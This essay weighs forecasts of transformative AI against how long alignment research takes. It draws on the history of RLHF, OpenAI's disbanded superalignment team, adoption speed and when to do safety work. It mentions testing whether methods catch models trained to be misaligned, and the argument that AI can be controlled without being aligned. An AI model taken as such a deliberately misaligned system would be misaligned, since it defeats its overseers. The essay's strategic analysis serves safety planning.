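In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on entirely than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

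The philosopher Toby Ord's forecast, in his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, falls between these. It is for the arrival of transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

| Forecaster | Capability | Even odds by | Condition or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | General AI, on sale and affordable | 2050 | If it comes before 2100; middle half of the range from 2039 to 2065 |
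| Superforecasters | The same | 2047 | If it comes before 2100 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% range from 3 to 100 years |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, because a laboratory could automate its own research long before anyone sold a system that did every office job well. Timing also matters, because the panel answered before that summer's mathematics results and METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

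That estimate was the biggest reason for the 2027 forecast. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and most gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the methods use METR's estimate directly and others extrapolate Anthropic's own figures. Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic commissioned METR's redacted report and was about to sell shares to the public. Both facts are reasons for caution, though neither shows that the estimate is wrong.

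The forecasts also move quickly, and a five-year research program can't be redesigned every time its deadline moves by two years. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecast dates for an automated coder, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In three months, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland and colleagues reported little further change in August, then made their large revision in November.

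Other forecasters have been more doubtful that AI research will speed up this much. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a very small survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. It asked how likely AI was to advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The superforecasters said they would go up to 18% if AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects. That would bring them close to the experts, who said the same result would hardly change their answer.

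Ord has little confidence in his median. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that used 2038 as the deadline for alignment, he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. His 10th percentile is three years away and his median is 12, so he gives a 10% chance that it arrives in a quarter of his median time or less. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which Ord reproduces, had the same ratio, with a 10th percentile one year away and a median four years away.

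Correcting each forecast for the error its critics suspect brings the dates much closer together. If the panel's 24-year wait has a ratio of 0.25, general AI arrives in 2032. If the forecast of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 turns out as badly as Bhabha's fusion forecast has so far, that date moves to around the end of 2030. The corrections were chosen to move one date earlier and the other later, so the near-agreement isn't independent evidence for the early 2030s. But the 2027 forecast would need a bigger error than Bhabha's to leave alignment work a comfortable amount of time.

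### Time lost before the work starts

Only part of the lead time is available for research. Somebody has to notice the forecast, funders have to agree that it matters, and then they have to hire researchers and find them computers. If that takes a year, a ten-year forecast leaves 18 months for research at a ratio of 0.25 and 19 years at a ratio of 2. If it takes three years, research at a ratio of 0.25 starts six months after the capability arrives.

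A three-year delay in responding to a warning is not extreme. Physicists knew by March 1939 that fission releases neutrons, but the United States did not begin the Manhattan Project until 1942, despite the war. By then, about half the time between the discovery and the first bomb test had passed. In AI, even noticing a change can take a long time. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its December 2024 survey, which is most of the lead time in an early case.

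### How long alignment methods have taken

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated its modern form in June 2017, mostly on video games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to what they wanted. A program learned to predict their choices, and the AI playing the game or controlling the robot then trained to get high scores from that program. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

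OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019, to summaries in 2020 and to general instruction-following in January 2022. ChatGPT brought it to the public that November, nearly five and a half years after the first paper. Researchers spent some of that time waiting for language models good enough to be worth training this way, so a hurried team with today's models could presumably go faster. But this method worked, and an average for alignment ideas must also include the failures.

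A method that takes that long needs almost six and a half years in total, including a year to get started. For a capability with a stated median of ten years, the chance of having that much time is 52% if the early and late cases get equal weight, and 29% if the early cases get 80% of the weight.

Even then, human feedback works only if people can supervise the AI, which they could not reliably do with systems much smarter than themselves, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In July 2023 the company set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning such systems within four years. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do the remaining work. To trust that researcher, OpenAI would need a way to train it on tasks people can't easily judge, a way to check the result,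 and a test of whether OpenAI's methods could catch models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

The four years end in July 2027, so it is too early to know whether the target will be met, but the team lasted less than one year. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured when it made the promise. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to that, according to six people familiar with its work, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One source told him that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. The team did publish a study in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people, in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned.

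OpenAI's four-year plan is poor evidence of how long alignment work takes, because the company mostly didn't carry it out. It is better evidence of the years lost when priorities change. OpenAI had also set a demanding standard for success, which included persuading other researchers that the problem was solved. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

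Automation could still shorten the work. If AI made alignment research 1.7 times as fast, the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI at Anthropic, five years of work would take about three. But AI would also speed up capabilities research, which would shorten the lead time. Alignment gains on capabilities only if it gets a larger share of the AI labor and chips, and the team that OpenAI set up to automate alignment research couldn't get the share of chips it had been promised. People also have to solve at least the first part of the alignment problem without an automated researcher, because they can't rely on its alignment research until it is trustworthy.

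### Whether slow adoption adds time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the date of a capability matters much less than these calculations suggest. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the benefits and risks of AI come when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Every stage between a new model and its wide use limits how fast AI can spread and gives people a chance to intervene. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from the delay is well known. Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

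They extend this to AI that improves itself. They think the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are mostly outside the system, so a better technical design won't remove them. They also think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this needs no scientific breakthrough. If they are right about control, the lead time for alignment matters much less, whenever powerful AI arrives.

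The evidence on how quickly AI is adopted is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of American employees used AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier, and that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. But counting users exaggerates the change. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

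The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals were slow to buy specialized AI to detect sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The more important part of the reply is that AI companies are lightly regulated and know how to use AI better than anyone, and little stops them from using their latest model the day it works, however slowly hospitals adopt AI.

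AI companies already use their own models internally. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic stated in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's internal goals for OpenAI of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It also points out that a model used internally may have far more access to a company's data and infrastructure than one that serves customers.

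Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. Several of those who expected secrecy worried about the lack of outside scrutiny. If companies do keep these models to themselves, the stage when Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to notice problems and respond would come late or take place inside a few companies.

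Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement between the two sides to whether AI needs experience with real users to advance. *AI 2027* has superintelligence emerging in relative isolation in a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor think each advance depends on that experience. If they are right, slow adoption also slows the development of capabilities. The mathematics results needed very little such experience, but an AI that runs a hospital would need a great deal.

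So the time adoption takes probably gives society extra years to prepare for effects that depend on millions of users, such as job losses. But it gives alignment researchers little extra time to make an automated AI researcher safe, because the people who build such a system are its first users.

### Which work to do early

In a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk, Ord argued that people should postpone much of the specialized research. His main reason, which he called nearsightedness, was that researchers working on a distant problem may choose the wrong problem or approach, or do work that later tools make easy. He thought it plausible that specialized research done too soon was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

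Other work is worth more if it comes early. Choosing a better direction, training people and raising money all help for longer if they happen sooner, and an hour spent on recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in order, and hiring more people at the end doesn't help much with that. Ord was least sure about this last point. Surveys at the time put human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, so he recommended concentrating on growth and direction for the next decade, which has now passed.

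In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave a reason to do more of the research early, and Ord added it to his own essay. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so each extra person makes a bigger difference. Cotton-Barratt suggests that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work. One more year of research then adds ten times as much to that chance when 100 years' worth of work has already been done as when 1,000 years' worth has.

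His model of the direct value of research compares AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon) with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (L, for later):

v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here v is the value of extra work now, p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. The median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work for the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

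Cotton-Barratt also built a model in which work today attracts more work later. This model uses the amount of work people have already done on each scenario, and the guesses gave 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which favors the later scenario by about half. He concluded that the two kinds of work were similarly valuable, with a weak case for doing more on early arrival.

The odds of early arrival have risen since then. If general AI comes before 2100, the panel's 2026 forecast implies about a 41% chance that it comes by 2046 and a 59% chance that it comes later, a ratio of 0.7 instead of 0.22. If the other guesses stay the same, the direct-value model now favors work for early arrival by a factor of about ten, and the growth model by a factor of two. Those guesses were rough even in 2015, when estimates of the total amount of future work ranged from 1.4 to 30. But the growth model favors work for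 early arrival once the chance of AI within 20 years passes 25%, and even a fairly conservative group of experts now puts the chance well above that.

Long projects can still be worth doing. In the same essay, Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives early. He also thinks that AI safety specialists may already be putting too much of their effort into preparing for the shortest timelines.

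But the discount depends heavily on the odds. With equal weights on early and late cases and a ten-year median, a five-year project has a 58% chance of finishing in time, so it is worth choosing only if its payoff when it does would be at least 1.7 times that of a quick project. With 80% of the weight on the early cases, the payoff has to be 2.8 times as large. Founding a research field might be that valuable, but an ordinary five-year research grant probably wouldn't be.

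### The cost of preparing too soon

Some early work is wasted. There were no large language models nine years before Ord's essay, and someone who had spent those years on the safety of a different kind of AI might have little to show for it. Training with human feedback, however, carried over from the simulated robots on which researchers tested it in 2017 to very different systems like ChatGPT, perhaps because it required few assumptions about the system being trained.

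Preparing for AI that arrives later than expected can also damage reputations. Cotton-Barratt points out that if AI doesn't come soon, people will look back and think there was never any chance that it would, so those who spent 20 years preparing will look foolish. Ord worries that many people will treat *AI 2027* as a failed prophecy if 2027 passes quietly, although Kokotajlo and colleagues' median forecasts were somewhat later when they published the scenario. Safety researchers who lose credibility this way may find it harder to get attention when the danger is closer.

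Alignment research is inexpensive compared with other precautions. If researchers start ten years too soon, the main losses are their salaries and the other work they could have done. Halting AI development ten years too soon would also mean losing medicines and other benefits that AI might have produced, and governments would find it hard to keep a halt in place for that long. So a 10% chance that a capability will arrive within two years can justify the research without justifying a halt.

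RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends preparing plans now and agreeing on events that would trigger a reassessment. Its examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Expensive measures can then wait until a trigger occurs, but the triggers need exact definitions. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and people could argue for months about whether that amounts to automating half of the research.

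Waiting for a trigger before starting work also uses up lead time. If METR's 50% time horizon keeps growing at its latest rate, it will go from 27 hours in November 2026 to 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027. An alignment program that waited until the horizon reached 80 hours and then needed five years would finish in 2032.
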